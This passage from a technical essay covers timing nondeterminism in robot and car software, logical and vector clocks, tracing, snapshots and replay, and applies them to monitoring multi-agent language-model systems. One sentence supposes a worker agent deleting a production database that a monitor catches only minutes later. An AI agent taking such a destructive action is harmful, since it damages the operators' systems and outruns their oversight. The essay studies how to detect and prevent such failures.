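1. Callback order. When several messages reach a node at about the same time, ROS 2 starts with whichever is ready first.
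2. Coordination across nodes. When data take two routes to the same node, computing times and network delays determine which arrives first.
3. Timers. Two timers with the same period start when their nodes happen to finish loading, so the gap between them differs from run to run. A long callback can also delay a timer's callback.

A test of the second source used four nodes. Every 100 milliseconds, node A sent messages to B and C. Each worked for a random time of up to 10 milliseconds, then passed a result to D. D handled B's result first in 49.0% of cases.

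The other two sources show up in a larger test, a synthetic benchmark with 24 nodes modelled on self-driving software. Teper and colleagues ran it 20 times for a minute each. The planner node receives six kinds of input, which make 15 pairs. For 12 of these pairs, the share of cycles in which one input came before the other shifted by more than ten percentage points between runs. For three pairs, the input that came first in nearly every cycle of one run came second in nearly every cycle of another.

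The average delay between a laser-scanner reading and the resulting command ranged from 2.8 milliseconds in one run to 87.4 in another, even excluding the first five seconds of each run. Readings that reach the planner wait for its 100-millisecond timer, for a time that depends on the offset between that timer and the scanner's. This offset is set at start-up and then persists, so a developer who watches a single run for an hour still sees only one offset.

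### A brake assistant that drops frames

AUTOSAR is a consortium that sets software standards for the car industry. Its Adaptive Platform is a newer standard for demanding applications such as self-driving cars. *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (Menard, Goens and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the platform's nondeterminism with a program that sets a number on a server, adds to it and reads it back. By default the platform gives each request its own thread, and the threads can run in any order, so the program prints one of four results, even though the code looks as if it must print 3.

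They then tested a brake assistant that the consortium supplies as a demonstration. A camera component sends a video frame about every 50 milliseconds to a component called Video Adapter, which passes it to Preprocessing to mark the lane. Computer Vision uses the frame and the lane data to find vehicles ahead and estimate their distance, and a final component decides whether to brake.

Each component after the camera wakes up every 50 milliseconds and reads an input buffer that holds one item. If the buffer is empty, the component does nothing until its next wake-up. If a new item arrives before the component has read the old one, the new item overwrites it.

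Suppose Preprocessing reads its buffer at 50, 100 and 150 milliseconds, and frames arrive at 49, 101 and 149. The first read gets frame 1. The second finds an empty buffer because frame 2 arrives a millisecond later, and frame 3 overwrites frame 2 before the third read. If Preprocessing had started 25 milliseconds later, it would have read at 75, 125 and 175 and received all three frames. Computer Vision can also combine a frame with the lane data of a different frame, because timing faults can affect its two inputs independently.

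Menard and colleagues ran the brake assistant 20 times with the same software on the same two small computers. Each run processed 100,000 frames and took about 83 minutes. The error rate, counting lost and mismatched inputs, averaged 5.60% but ranged from 0.018% to 22.25%. Most runs mainly lost frames at Computer Vision, but some mainly lost frames at Preprocessing or lists of vehicles at the last component.

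The error rate seems to depend strongly on the offsets between the components' wake-up times, which are set by when each component starts. Menard and colleagues present this as an interpretation, but it fits the mechanism well. A longer test is therefore a poor substitute for more restarts. Twenty runs of 5,000 frames would probably have revealed more about the brake assistant than one run of 100,000.

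### Gear and speed in the wrong order

Autoware.Auto is open-source self-driving software built on ROS 2. Bateni, Lohstroh and colleagues conclude in *Risk and Mitigation of Nondeterminism in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) that nondeterminism compromises Autoware.Auto's safety. An earlier paper on the same software, *Xronos* (Bateni, Lohstroh and colleagues, 2022), contains the detailed figures.

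The interface to the vehicle reports the gear on one topic and the speed on another. In their test, it sends four messages:

1. The gear is "drive".
2. The speed is positive (the car is moving forward).
3. The gear is "reverse".
4. The speed is negative (the car is moving backward).

ROS 2 preserves message order within each topic but not between topics. The four messages can therefore arrive in six orders, like the four events of T and E. If they arrive in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the component that plans the car's behavior receives a negative speed while its stored gear is still "drive".

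The developer has two bad options. If the program treats this combination as a fault, tests will occasionally fail when nothing is wrong with the car. If the program ignores it, it will also ignore a car that really is rolling backward in a forward gear.

Bateni and colleagues ran each version of the test 300,000 times. Under normal load, a check for the wrong combination passed 99.8% of the time. If failures are independent, a developer who runs the check 100 times has an 82% chance of seeing no failures. When the researchers flooded the system with messages, errors became about a hundred times as common, and some messages disappeared.

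A second problem concerns parking. To back into a space, the planning component signals the controller to stop the car and, at the same time, signals the vehicle interface to shift into reverse. If the second command took effect first, the car would try to change gear while still moving. Autoware.Auto's developers had prevented this with complicated code that accounts for the middleware's timing by handling all pending driving commands before any gear change.

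One study used a brake assistant that AUTOSAR doesn't intend for real vehicles, and the other connected Autoware.Auto to a simulator. Neither tested a car on the road. The results show that timing faults occur in published software, but not how often they cause accidents.

A related fault affected a real aircraft, the Ingenuity helicopter on Mars, on May 22, 2021. About 54 seconds into its sixth flight, a glitch lost a single navigation image and caused all later images to arrive with wrong timestamps, which NASA considers more important than the loss itself. According to Spaceflight Now's *Mars helicopter ‘muscles through’ navigation glitch on sixth flight*, the camera takes 30 pictures a second, and the navigation software compares them to estimate the helicopter's motion. The wrong timestamps made the software's corrections wrong. Prothom Alo's *Navigation glitch sends NASA's Mars helicopter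 on excursion* quotes a post by the chief pilot, who wrote that the helicopter swung back and forth, at times tilting by more than 20 degrees, before it landed safely. NASA's account describes missing and mislabelled data, not two messages in the wrong order, but the incident shows how much wrong timestamps can disrupt a system that relies on them.

### Order by logical time

Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating components, removes the effect of arrival order by using logical time, which means timestamps assigned by rule. It leaves the components' own code in ordinary languages such as C++ or Python. Its rules are:

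1. Every event carries a tag (t, m), where t is a time and m is a counter that separates events with the same t.
2. Each component handles events in the order of their tags.
3. If two events at the same component have the same tag, a fixed order in the program decides which comes first.

A component's output gets the same tag as the input that triggered it, unless the developer adds a delay. Computing therefore takes no logical time, however long it takes on the machine. Input from outside, such as a camera frame, gets its tag from the clock on arrival. That step remains nondeterministic, but the tags determine everything after it. In the four-node test, B's and C's results reached D with the same tag, and D handled B's first every time.

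Investigators can also use logical clocks to work out the order of events after a run. Lingua Franca's tags control that order during the run, so a component that has received a message with tag 10 can't safely handle it while a message with tag 9 may still be on its way.

Menard and colleagues solve this with three limits. D is the sender's deadline, the longest it may take to send a message after the time in the message's tag. L is the longest the network may take to deliver it. E is the largest possible difference between the two machines' clocks. A message tagged t then arrives no later than

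t + D + L + E

on the receiver's clock, and the receiver handles it at exactly that time. Any message with an earlier tag has an earlier latest arrival, so it must already be there. If a message arrives after its time, one of the three limits was wrong, and the program can detect this and respond.

For the brake assistant, they set deadlines of 5, 25, 25 and 5 milliseconds and allowed 5 milliseconds for each link. All four components ran on one machine, so E = 0. For a frame that reaches Video Adapter at time 0, the schedule is:

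| Component | Starts on the frame (ms) | Sends its result by (ms) | Next component starts (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Adapter | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Preprocessing | 10 | 35 | 40 |
| Computer Vision | 40 | 65 | 70 |
| Brake decision | 70 | 75 | |

The decision is ready after at most 75 milliseconds. If Computer Vision finishes in 8 milliseconds instead of 25, the last component still waits until 70. This wait is a drawback of the fixed order, although the original design also delays frames, by up to 50 milliseconds at each buffer. The frame and the lane data now reach Computer Vision with the same tag, and the program reports an error if one of them is missing.

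With these settings, Menard and colleagues got correct and deterministic runs. But they had estimated the limits, and the guarantee holds only if the estimates are high enough. A developer can also set a limit too low on purpose. In *Deterministic Reactive Programming for Cyber-physical Systems*, Menard (2024) found that cutting Computer Vision's deadline to about 12 milliseconds produced errors in about 2% of cases. The shorter deadline would bring the decision forward to 62 milliseconds. This tradeoff could be acceptable in some applications, and unlike in the original brake assistant, the developer chooses the error rate and can see every error.

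### Waiting for permission instead

*Xronos* also presents a method that needs no time limits. A central coordinator tracks how far each component has advanced in logical time. A component may handle an event only after the coordinator confirms that no message with an earlier tag can still reach it.

Bateni and colleagues compared the two methods on the gear and speed messages. Central permission produced no errors in 300,000 runs, but Autoware.Auto responded much more slowly because every message passed through the coordinator and needed several control messages. With time limits, the delay was considerably smaller, and no errors occurred as long as the sequence repeated no more than once per millisecond and components waited 5 milliseconds. Errors appeared at higher rates, though the software could detect them. When the sequence repeated every 0.1 milliseconds or faster, which is unrealistic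 for a car, components had to wait several seconds to avoid all errors.

If the network fails, a component that needs permission to proceed stops, while one that relies on time limits continues and may handle messages in the wrong order. The better behaviour depends on the task. Bateni and colleagues suggest that an emergency brake should act on incomplete data, whereas a car about to enter an intersection should wait. Lee, Akella and colleagues (2023) developed methods for making this choice for each application.

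### Three tools from 2026

Rewriting a robot's software in a new language is expensive, so recent work tries to make existing ROS 2 programs deterministic.

The simplest way to make callback order repeatable is to give up concurrency. *RSLCPP* (Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues, 2026) loads all nodes into one process and runs their callbacks one at a time on a single thread. A simulated clock stands still until every ready callback has finished, then jumps to the next timer. The order therefore doesn't depend on how long each callback takes to run.

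To test this, they built a set of nodes that each stored a hash, a short code computed from data. Every callback updated its node's hash using the callback's identity, the simulated time, the old hash and any incoming message, so one callback out of place would almost certainly change the final value. Each callback also paused for a random time of up to 20 milliseconds. They ran the system 100 times on each of six processor models, and all 600 runs ended with identical hashes.

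They also tested a program that estimates a vehicle's path from laser scans. Under ordinary ROS 2, its accuracy varied from run to run on two server processors, while a fast desktop processor gave the same result every time. A developer who tested only on the desktop could easily have concluded the program was deterministic. With RSLCPP, all runs on all machines gave identical results.

RSLCPP is for simulation and testing, not for controlling a robot. Its nodes can't communicate with anything outside the process, and a callback that never finishes halts everything. Sagmeister and colleagues stress that they showed determinism by experiment and did not prove it. The real robot still runs asynchronously, so it can encounter faults that depend on an execution order the simulation never uses. RSLCPP lets developers add artificial message delays to look for such faults.

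Teper and colleagues' tool, published in June 2026, keeps the concurrency. It analyzes a ROS 2 program and generates a Lingua Franca program that calls the original callbacks in the order of their tags. In the benchmark with 24 nodes, each of the 15 pairs of inputs had the same order in all 20 runs of the generated program. The average delay in every run was 100.8 to 100.9 milliseconds, which was predictable but longer than the average in any run under ordinary ROS 2. The two timers start together, so each scanner reading waits almost a full period. A developer could set a different gap between the timers, and it would stay fixed.

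The tool rejects programs with features it can't order by logical time. Each topic can have only one publisher, because ROS 2 puts all messages on a topic into one queue in order of arrival. Callbacks can't block while waiting for another node to respond. The set of nodes and connections must stay fixed during a run.

*One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, Uppsala University, November 2026) presents a scheme that fixes in advance when each callback reads its input and when its output becomes available. In the paper's example, a detector reads an image at 30 milliseconds. Its result becomes available at 55 milliseconds and reaches the planner at 59, even if the detector finishes much earlier. The planner runs at 60, so it always uses this result.

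When a callback has nothing to send, for instance because the detector found no object, it sends an empty record so that the receiver does not wait for a message. As a result, the simulator can determine before the run which callbacks depend on which others, and it can run independent ones in parallel and out of order without changing the outcome. On a 256-core machine, it simulated ten seconds of a 64-vehicle fleet in 1.0 second, compared with 228 seconds when it ran callbacks one at a time.

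The scheme doesn't yet allow a node to have several publishers on the same topic, or connections that change during a run. It is also only a simulator so far. Huang and colleagues say a final step would be to generate code that behaves the same way on a real robot.

### What carries over to language-model agents

The brake assistant, which involved no language model, shows that asynchrony is enough to make a system unpredictable. Menard and colleagues counted lost and mismatched inputs, regardless of the vision software's results, and the rate of these errors differed more than a thousandfold between runs.

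The percentages don't apply to agent systems, because they depend on one-slot buffers and 50-millisecond timers. Agent systems probably lose or misorder far fewer messages, but each error matters more. A brake assistant that loses a frame gets another one 50 milliseconds later, whereas no second message follows if an agent system loses E's "cleanup done".

Time limits work badly for agents. A developer can plausibly promise that lane detection takes at most 25 milliseconds, but a worker that usually reports after 2 minutes may sometimes need 20 minutes. With D set to 20 minutes, M would handle every report 20 minutes after the worker's start, even if all the reports arrived after 2 minutes. A barrier would be faster because it ends when the last result arrives. With D set to 5 minutes, M would wait less but would sometimes receive a report too late, which the system would at least detect.

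Waiting for permission suits agents better because it doesn't require a limit on how long an agent can take. The extra control messages that slowed Autoware.Auto so much would add little delay compared with a model call that takes a minute. A slow worker would delay only the components that depend on its messages, whereas a barrier across the whole system delays every component.

Both methods order messages, but T and E conflict over a folder. Menard warns that programmers can lose the guarantee by letting components use shared data directly. To restore the guarantee, the developer would have to turn every read and write of the folder into a tagged message, which is difficult if agents can run any command.

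The fixed structure is another obstacle because some coordinators create workers during the run and choose which components to contact, whereas robots usually have the same nodes from start to finish. Lingua Franca's underlying theory allows a program to change its own structure, but Menard wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully implemented this.

Huang and colleagues prove that their scheme gives a program exactly one behavior for given inputs. But they assume that each callback always returns the same output for the same input and state, which is not true of a language model on an ordinary server.

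The first part of their proof still holds when callbacks are nondeterministic. It establishes which callbacks run, in what order, and which message each one reads, and these depend only on the program's structure, timers and delays. Only the next step, about the content of the messages, needs deterministic callbacks. If each worker's whole task counted as one callback, with one fixed time for reading and one for writing, the order would be the same in every run even if the models' replies differed. An investigator who saw two runs diverge could then rule out the schedule and look at the models and tools. Nobody in these studies has tried this with agents, but it would make it easier to tell a race from a model error.

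A simulated clock would make such tests practical, because it can be paused while a model generates a reply. A three-minute reply could count as ten seconds of simulated time. The tools would have to be simulated as well, since a live website or a user would not pause with the clock.

In the repaired brake assistant, Computer Vision accepts a frame and lane data only if their tags match, and this check needs neither a time limit nor a fixed structure. The version check suggested earlier for M follows the same rule. If M also named the version in its release command, it would release the version T had tested even if E saved a new one in the meantime.

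## Reconstructing the order of events and monitoring a running system

Few agent systems tag their events the way the repaired brake assistant does. An investigator usually has a separate log from each component and has to work out the order of events afterwards. A monitor must do the same while the system is running, with less time and before all the log entries have arrived.

### Why sorting by timestamp can fail

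Merging logs from different machines and sorting the entries by time can put events in the wrong order if the machines' clocks disagree. Lecture slides from UC Irvine give an example from an airline. Server A sells the last seat on a flight and logs the sale at 9:15:32 by its own clock. It then sends "flight full" to server B, whose clock is more than five minutes slow, and B logs the message at 9:10:10. In the merged log, the flight appears to be full before the last seat is sold.

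Clocks are rarely that far apart. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) puts the drift of a typical quartz clock at about one part in a million, or 0.09 seconds a day, and computers correct it by comparing clocks over the network. The remaining error matters only when two events are close together in time. Suppose T and E run on machines whose clocks differ by 50 milliseconds. If their reports are a minute apart, sorting puts them in the right order. But if T loads the files 20 milliseconds before E saves, sorting can reverse the two events, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that T tested version 2.

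Agents on one machine share a clock, which removes most of this error if the log records when each event happened rather than when its entry was written to the file.

### Happened-before and Lamport clocks

Lamport showed how to order events without relying on clocks at all. An event a happened before an event b, written a → b, in these cases only:

1. The same component performed both, a first.
2. a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt.
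3. There is a third event c with a → c and c → b.

In effect, a → b means that a could have influenced b. If neither event happened before the other, they are concurrent. Concurrent events need not be simultaneous. Even if E saves its work an hour after T reports, the two events are concurrent unless a chain of messages connects them.

A Lamport clock is a counter that each component increases by 1 before every event and attaches to every message it sends. When a component receives a message with a higher value than its own counter, it raises its counter to that value, then adds 1 for the receipt. If a → b, a always gets the smaller number, so sorting by these numbers never puts an effect before its cause. At the airline, if server A's counter stood at 41 when it sent "flight full", B would log the message at 42 or higher, however slow B's wall clock was.

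An event with a smaller number did not necessarily influence one with a larger number, though. Even if two workers never communicate, their events are numbered, and one number will often be smaller by chance. Lamport breaks ties using a fixed, arbitrary order of the components. The result is one possible order of events, and an investigator can't tell which parts of it the system enforced.

### Vector clocks

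Friedemann Mattern and Fidge, in *Timestamps in Message-Passing Systems That Preserve the Partial Ordering*, solved this in the late 1980s by replacing the single counter with a list, or vector, that has one entry per component. In Mattern's version:

1. All entries start at zero.
2. Before each of its own events, a component adds 1 to its own entry.
3. It attaches the whole vector to every message it sends.
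4. When it receives a message, it also compares the two vectors entry by entry and keeps the larger number each time.

(Fidge's rules also add 1 to the sender's entry on receipt, which changes the numbers but not the idea.)

Each entry in an event's vector counts how many of another component's events could have influenced that event. Event a happened before event b (a → b) exactly when no entry in a's vector is larger than the matching entry in b's and at least one is smaller. If each vector has an entry larger than the other's, the events are concurrent.

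Here are both kinds of clock for the untested release, with the vector entries in the order M, T, E. M's two assignments count as one event.

| Event | Lamport clock | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|
| M assigns both tasks | 1 | [1,0,0] |
| T receives its task and loads version 1 | 2 | [1,1,0] |
| T reports "passed" | 3 | [1,2,0] |
| E receives its task and opens the folder | 2 | [1,0,1] |
| E saves version 2 | 3 | [1,0,2] |

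T's report and E's save have the same Lamport clock value. The vector clocks show that M's assignment happened before both. They also show that the report and the save are incomparable, because the report has the larger second entry and the save has the larger third entry. Nothing E did after M's assignment could have influenced T's report, so the report cannot have covered version 2.

That conclusion holds only if the folder takes part in the scheme. Lamport gives the example of a person who enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend, who enters another request on a second computer. The system may put the friend's request first, because it has no record of the call. Agents can likewise pass information through an ordinary shared folder without the system recording it. If T had loaded version 2 from such a folder, the vectors would be the same as in the table.

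The system can fix this by storing E's vector with the file and having every agent that opens the file merge it, as if it were a message. If T had loaded version 2, its report would then carry [1,2,2], which comes after E's save. If the report carries [1,2,0] instead, the investigator can conclude that T did not load version 2, and M could do the same before releasing anything. For a single file, a version number is simpler and works as well. Vectors are worth the added complexity when a file influences an agent indirectly through other agents, for example when T relies on a summary by another worker that had read version 2.

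### Possible influence is all the vectors show

Suppose T loads version 1 and starts its tests. While they run, E saves version 2 and tells T that the cleanup is done. T receives the message and then reports "passed" with the vector [1,3,3]. The vectors now place E's save before T's report, even though the tests covered version 1. Incomparable vectors rule out influence between two events, but comparable vectors show only that the earlier event could have influenced the later one.

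Over a long run, the vectors rule out fewer and fewer possible influences. Once M has read E's report, everything E did up to then counts as a possible influence on everything M does later. This is true even if the report did not affect the output of M's model, or if the software has since removed the report from the context to save space.

The investigator also has to decide what counts as an agent receiving a message. Lamport observes that receipt can mean either when a message reaches the machine or when a program handles it, and the choice affects the order of events. For agents, the useful moment is when the text enters a prompt. If a log merges vector clocks on arrival, a message that reaches a Claude Code worker in mid-response counts as an influence on that response, although the message was not yet in the model's prompt.

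AutoGen is harder to handle because one agent can process two messages at once, while Lamport's definition requires each component's events to form a single sequence. If M asks its model about T's report and E's report arrives before the reply, M's vector will include E's work even though the prompt didn't contain it. Giving each model call its own entry would fix this but would make the vectors longer.

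A system with a hundred workers would attach a hundred small numbers to each message, which is little compared with a typical prompt. Fidge's method also handles components that appear during a run. Each component adds an entry for a new one when it first receives information from it, directly or indirectly, and treats a missing entry as zero. This suits coordinators that create workers during a run, unlike the fixed structure of a Lingua Franca program.

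### Distributed tracing

Tracing tools take a simpler approach and record which piece of work started which. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010), in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, describe how Google follows one request across thousands of machines. Dapper records each piece of work as a span, with a name, a start time and an end time. Every span carries its own ID, the ID of the parent span that started it, and an ID that all spans of the request share. The software can use these IDs to rebuild the whole request as a tree.

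When a program sets work aside for later, Dapper stores the IDs with it, so the tree still shows what started the work. Google's tools also use the order of messages to correct for clock errors. A server can't receive a request before the client sends it, or send a reply after the client receives it, so the client's send and receive times set lower and upper limits on the server's times.

A tree represents nested calls well. When M calls T and T calls a testing tool, the tool may return to T and T then return to M. In that case, each span lies inside its parent span, and each result goes back to the component that made the call.

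The tree fits M's decision to release much less well, because that decision depends on two reports. T's task, E's task and the decision are three children of M's run, which shows that M started all three but not which reports were in the prompt when M decided. OpenTelemetry, the format that most new tracing tools share, lets a span link to spans other than its parent, so a developer can link the decision to both reports. After a barrier, an investigator could work out those links without any record, since M's next prompt contains every result. An asynchronous M may have read both reports, one or neither, and without the links the trace looks the same in each case.

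Sigelman and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with Dapper, their tracing system. If a program handles several requests together, for example when writing to a disk, Dapper assigns the whole batch to one of them, which then appears responsible for more work than it caused.

### What tracing costs

In one of Google's web search clusters, tracing every request raised the average response time by 16.3% and lowered throughput by 1.48%. Tracing one request in 16 had no effect larger than the measurement error. Google found that tracing one in 1,024 was often enough for busy services, because any pattern worth noticing would occur thousands of times.

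Sampling like that would be useless for M's release, which happened once. Comparable measurements for agents are lacking, but tracing everything would probably add little delay. Dapper took about 0.2 microseconds to create a span. At that speed, a run with 1,500 tool calls would spend less than a millisecond creating spans, not counting the writing to disk, while a single model call takes seconds.

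Dapper's spans averaged 426 bytes, partly because Google left out message content for privacy reasons. Someone investigating an agent needs that content, which takes up much more space because agents resend their history at every step. If a prompt grows by 2,000 tokens per step, the prompts for 50 steps total about 2.5 million tokens, or roughly 10 megabytes of text. A tool that stores each passage only once would need about 0.4 megabytes.

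Coverage is probably the bigger difference. Nearly all of Google's programs used the same few communication libraries, so adding Dapper to them covered almost everything, and only 73 applications out of thousands needed manual work to pass the IDs along. Agent developers use many frameworks, and OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says that adding tracing to each new one takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

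### What the conventions specify for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose conventions fix the names and contents of spans, so different tools can read the same trace. The spring 2026 text of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. A companion page covers single model calls. According to Greptime (2026), a database company's blog, version 1.41 distinguishes invoking an agent on a remote service from invoking one inside the local framework. An investigator can use this distinction to tell whether a second machine's clock may be involved.

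None of these span types represents a message between two agents that are already running, such as a correction from M while T is testing. A read or write of the shared folder appears only if the agent uses a tool that records it, and that tool's span doesn't by itself record which version the agent read. Greptime also reports that the conventions have dropped the separate events they once defined for each message in a model's conversation.

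Monitoring companies fill some of the gaps. Honeycomb requires an ID that groups all traces from one agent conversation, which keeps T's and E's spans together but doesn't put them in order. Honeycomb also warns in its documentation that a tool call may silently drop its result, and that an error in a child span may never reach the parent. A monitor that checks only M's own span would then find no error.

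The conventions still have the status "Development". Tracing libraries written for version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep producing the old format unless a developer switches them, so T's and E's traces may describe the same kind of event in different terms. *Day 29｜展望*, a practitioner's post from October (Fngi, 2026), warns that a monitoring screen that filters by a particular name can lose data after an update without any error message. Fngi considers the conventions fairly mature for single model calls but still taking shape for how agents work together.

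Access to traces is improving faster than their content. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export as a public beta in October. The export covers both direct calls to Anthropic's models and the agents that Anthropic hosts.

### Taking a consistent picture of a running system

Suppose a monitor checks whether all work has finished by asking each agent in turn whether it is idle. T reports that it is idle, and a moment later E does too. But just before going idle, E sent T a request to repeat a test, and the request has not yet arrived. The monitor would be wrong to conclude that the work is finished, even though both agents answered correctly.

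A monitor that also records messages in flight can still be inaccurate if it records them at the wrong time. *Distributed Snapshots*, by Chandy and Lamport, gives an example in which two processes pass a single token back and forth. If the monitor records the sender before the token is sent and the connection afterwards, the combined record contains two tokens. If it records the connection before the token is sent and the sender afterwards, the record contains none.

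Their algorithm, published in 1985, prevents this with a special message called a marker:

1. One component starts by recording its own state. It then sends a marker on each of its outgoing connections before it sends anything else.
2. A component that receives a marker and hasn't yet recorded its state does so at once. It records the connection on which the marker came as empty and sends markers on all its own outgoing connections.
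3. If a component has already recorded its state when a marker arrives, it records every message that came on that connection since then. Those are the messages that were in flight.

In the example with T and E, E's request to repeat the test would appear either in T's recorded state or among the messages in flight. The agents keep working during the recording. The framework could handle the markers without waiting for a model to finish its reply.

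The snapshot may show a combination of states that never existed at any one instant, but the system could have passed through that combination between its state when the snapshot began and its state when the snapshot ended. This makes snapshots reliable for detecting stable properties, which are conditions that stay true once they become true. Examples are "all work has finished" and a deadlock like the earlier one between E and F. "M is about to release an untested version" is not stable, because it stops being true when M releases the version a few seconds later.

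Chandy and Lamport assume that connections deliver every message, in the order sent, and that components share no memory. A message bus that drops events violates the first assumption. A shared folder violates the second unless the folder is modeled as a component and every read and write as a message.

### Possibly or definitely

To detect a condition that comes and goes, a monitor has to consider every state the system may have passed through. Marzullo and Neiger, in *Detection of Global State Predicates*, point out that a monitor inside the system cannot observe a run as a single total order of events. Cooper and Marzullo (1991), in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, therefore give two definitions. A condition possibly held if it was true at some point in at least one order of events that fits the observed messages, and it definitely held if it was true at some point in every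 such order.

Take the condition "T and E are both at work in the folder". T is at work from opening the folder until its report, and E from opening the folder until its save. After M's assignment, the possible states form a grid:

| | E hasn't started | E at work | E has saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| T hasn't started | start | | |
| T at work | | both at work | |
| T has reported | | | end |

Each event moves the system one cell down or one cell to the right. Six routes lead from start to end, and four of them pass through the middle cell. The other two go around it because one worker finishes before the other starts. T and E were therefore possibly, but not definitely, at work together. If T had asked E a question during its tests, E had answered before saving, and T had received the answer before reporting, the messages would rule out the two routes around the middle cell. The overlap would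 then be definite, whatever the clocks showed.

To check this, the monitor collects vector timestamps and works through the grid level by level, where each level contains the states reached after the same number of events. At each level, it builds all the states that the timestamps allow. It reports "possibly" as soon as one of them meets the condition. For "definitely", it discards the states that meet the condition and continues from the rest. If no states are left at some level, every route passes through a state that meets the condition.

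A component with ten events can be in any of 11 positions, from no events completed to all ten. Three such components have up to 11³ = 1,331 combinations of positions, and ten have up to about 26 billion. Messages between components rule out many of these, but in the worst case the number still grows exponentially with the number of components.

Cooper and Marzullo suggest that components report only events that could change the condition. T and E each have two such events, so the grid has only nine cells. Stoller, Unnikrishnan and Liu, in *Efficient Detection of Global Properties in Distributed Systems Using Partial-Order Methods*, cut the search further by skipping orders that can't affect the answer. Wall clocks can also help if the maximum difference between them is known. *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* finds that using them usually takes less computation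 than relying on happened-before. Agents seem well suited to this method because many of their steps are seconds apart, so clocks that agree to within 50 milliseconds can put most of them in order.

A "possibly" alarm can go off even when the run never reached the bad state. Cooper and Marzullo still consider it valuable because a program that could have reached a bad state almost certainly has a bug. That argument is convincing for a developer who is testing, but weaker for someone deciding whether to stop twenty agents in the middle of a job.

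### Monitoring at a barrier and during an asynchronous run

A third worker, F, needs 20 minutes for an unrelated task. T loads version 1 at the start, E saves version 2 after 1 minute, and T reports "passed, version 1" after 2 minutes.

With a barrier, a monitor can wait until minute 20 and then check a single state. By then all workers have stopped and no reports are in flight, so the monitor doesn't need snapshots or grids. It compares the version in the folder with the version in T's report, finds that they differ and alerts M, which hasn't acted yet. The alarm comes 19 minutes after E's save, but in time to prevent the release. However, the barrier delays T's second test until minute 20, when it could have started at minute 1.

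The barrier gives no such protection against the workers' own actions. If E deletes a production database in minute 2, the monitor detects this 18 minutes later. The monitor can also miss temporary problems. E might save a broken version of the program, and T might load it before E notices the mistake and restores the original. At minute 20, the folder then contains the original program and a report that its tests failed, but no record of the broken version that T loaded.

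In an asynchronous run, a monitor could raise the alarm soon after minute 1 and have T start again. How soon depends on how quickly events reach it. In Dapper, half of the trace data reached the central store within 15 seconds. About three quarters of the time, 98% arrived within two minutes, but the rest of the time, reaching 98% could take many hours. Google's engineers could get data within seconds by querying the machines directly. Long tasks add a further delay because OpenTelemetry software normally sends a span only after it has ended. The span for a 20-minute tool call arrives after 20 minutes, just as it would at a barrier.

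M doesn't wait for the monitor. If M reads T's report after 2 minutes and releases 10 seconds later, the record of E's save has 70 seconds to arrive. A typical record would arrive in time, but a slow one would not, and the monitor would then detect the bad release only after it had happened. Kshemkalyani and Singhal (2008) note in *Global Predicate Detection* that a monitor that checks only at intervals can miss a short-lived state altogether.

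Events that arrive out of order also cause false alarms. Suppose M correctly releases version 1 by name, and E saves version 2 a moment later. If the record of E's save reaches the monitor first, M appears to have released an outdated version. The monitor would need vectors to identify the two events as concurrent and report that M only possibly released outdated code.

A faster monitor shortens these delays but may still be too late. Cooper and Marzullo offer a third option besides "possibly" and "definitely", establishing that a condition holds right now. Before a component does anything that could make the condition false, it notifies the monitor and pauses. The monitor reads all messages still on their way to it, decides whether the condition holds, and lets the component continue. The pause can change what happens, for instance if another component times out, but it would usually be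 short compared with a minute-long model call.

For M, the condition to protect is that T has tested the version in the folder. E's next save would make this false, so E would have to ask before saving, and M would have to ask before releasing. This puts a small barrier around those two actions while F and everyone else keep working.

Cooper and Marzullo also describe a safety device for industrial pressure vessels in which the pressure sensor connects directly to the shutoff valve and closes it before reporting to the monitoring system. In M's case, the release tool itself could block any version without a matching test report and then send the alarm. Even if the monitor ran a minute late, no untested version would get out.

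## Recording a run and replaying it

A trace lets an investigator read about M's run. A replay lets them go through the run again, stop at any point and see what each agent had in its prompt. A developer can also use the replay to test a repair on the run that went wrong, instead of on a fresh run that might have gone right without the repair.

### Record what varies and recompute the rest

Replay tools work because most software is deterministic. They record everything that enters a program from outside, plus every choice inside it that could have gone differently. Then they run the program again, using the recorded values in place of live ones. If the recording is complete, the second run passes through the same states as the first.

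The values that come from outside an agent system are mainly model replies, tool results, user messages, clock readings and random numbers. The choices made inside it are scheduling decisions, such as which of two waiting reports M handles first. The code that assembles prompts and passes messages is ordinary software, so a replay can recompute its work. *Proof of Execution* (2026) sorts an agent's dependencies into three classes: deterministic ones, which a replay can recompute; those a recorder can capture, which a replay can read from stored copies; and nondeterministic ones that were not captured, for which a replay offers no guarantee.

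In some products, "replay" means sending recorded inputs to a live model, which may answer differently. *NovaFabric* (2026) presents a recording tool with four replay modes and claims determinism only for the mode that uses stored model replies in place of live ones.

### From Instant Replay to rr

Researchers developed record and replay for conventional parallel programs, where the schedule is usually the main thing that varies. *Debugging Parallel Programs with Instant Replay* (LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey, 1987) describes a program that searches for a knight's tour, a path on which a chess knight visits every square once. Three runs with the same input took 18, 38 and 52 seconds and found three different tours, because the processes reached a shared task list in different orders.

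Instant Replay records only the order in which processes access shared objects. It treats all communication as reads and writes of these objects, gives each object a version number, and has every process note which versions it used. During replay, a process that originally read version 7 of an object waits until that version exists. The tool doesn't need to store the data because each process, given the same inputs in the same order, computes the same outputs for the others to read.

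This made the recording very small. For a program that solved a large system of equations on 64 processors, the order took 400 kilobytes, while the contents of all messages would have taken more than 150 megabytes. In a similar test, recording added less than 1% to the running time.

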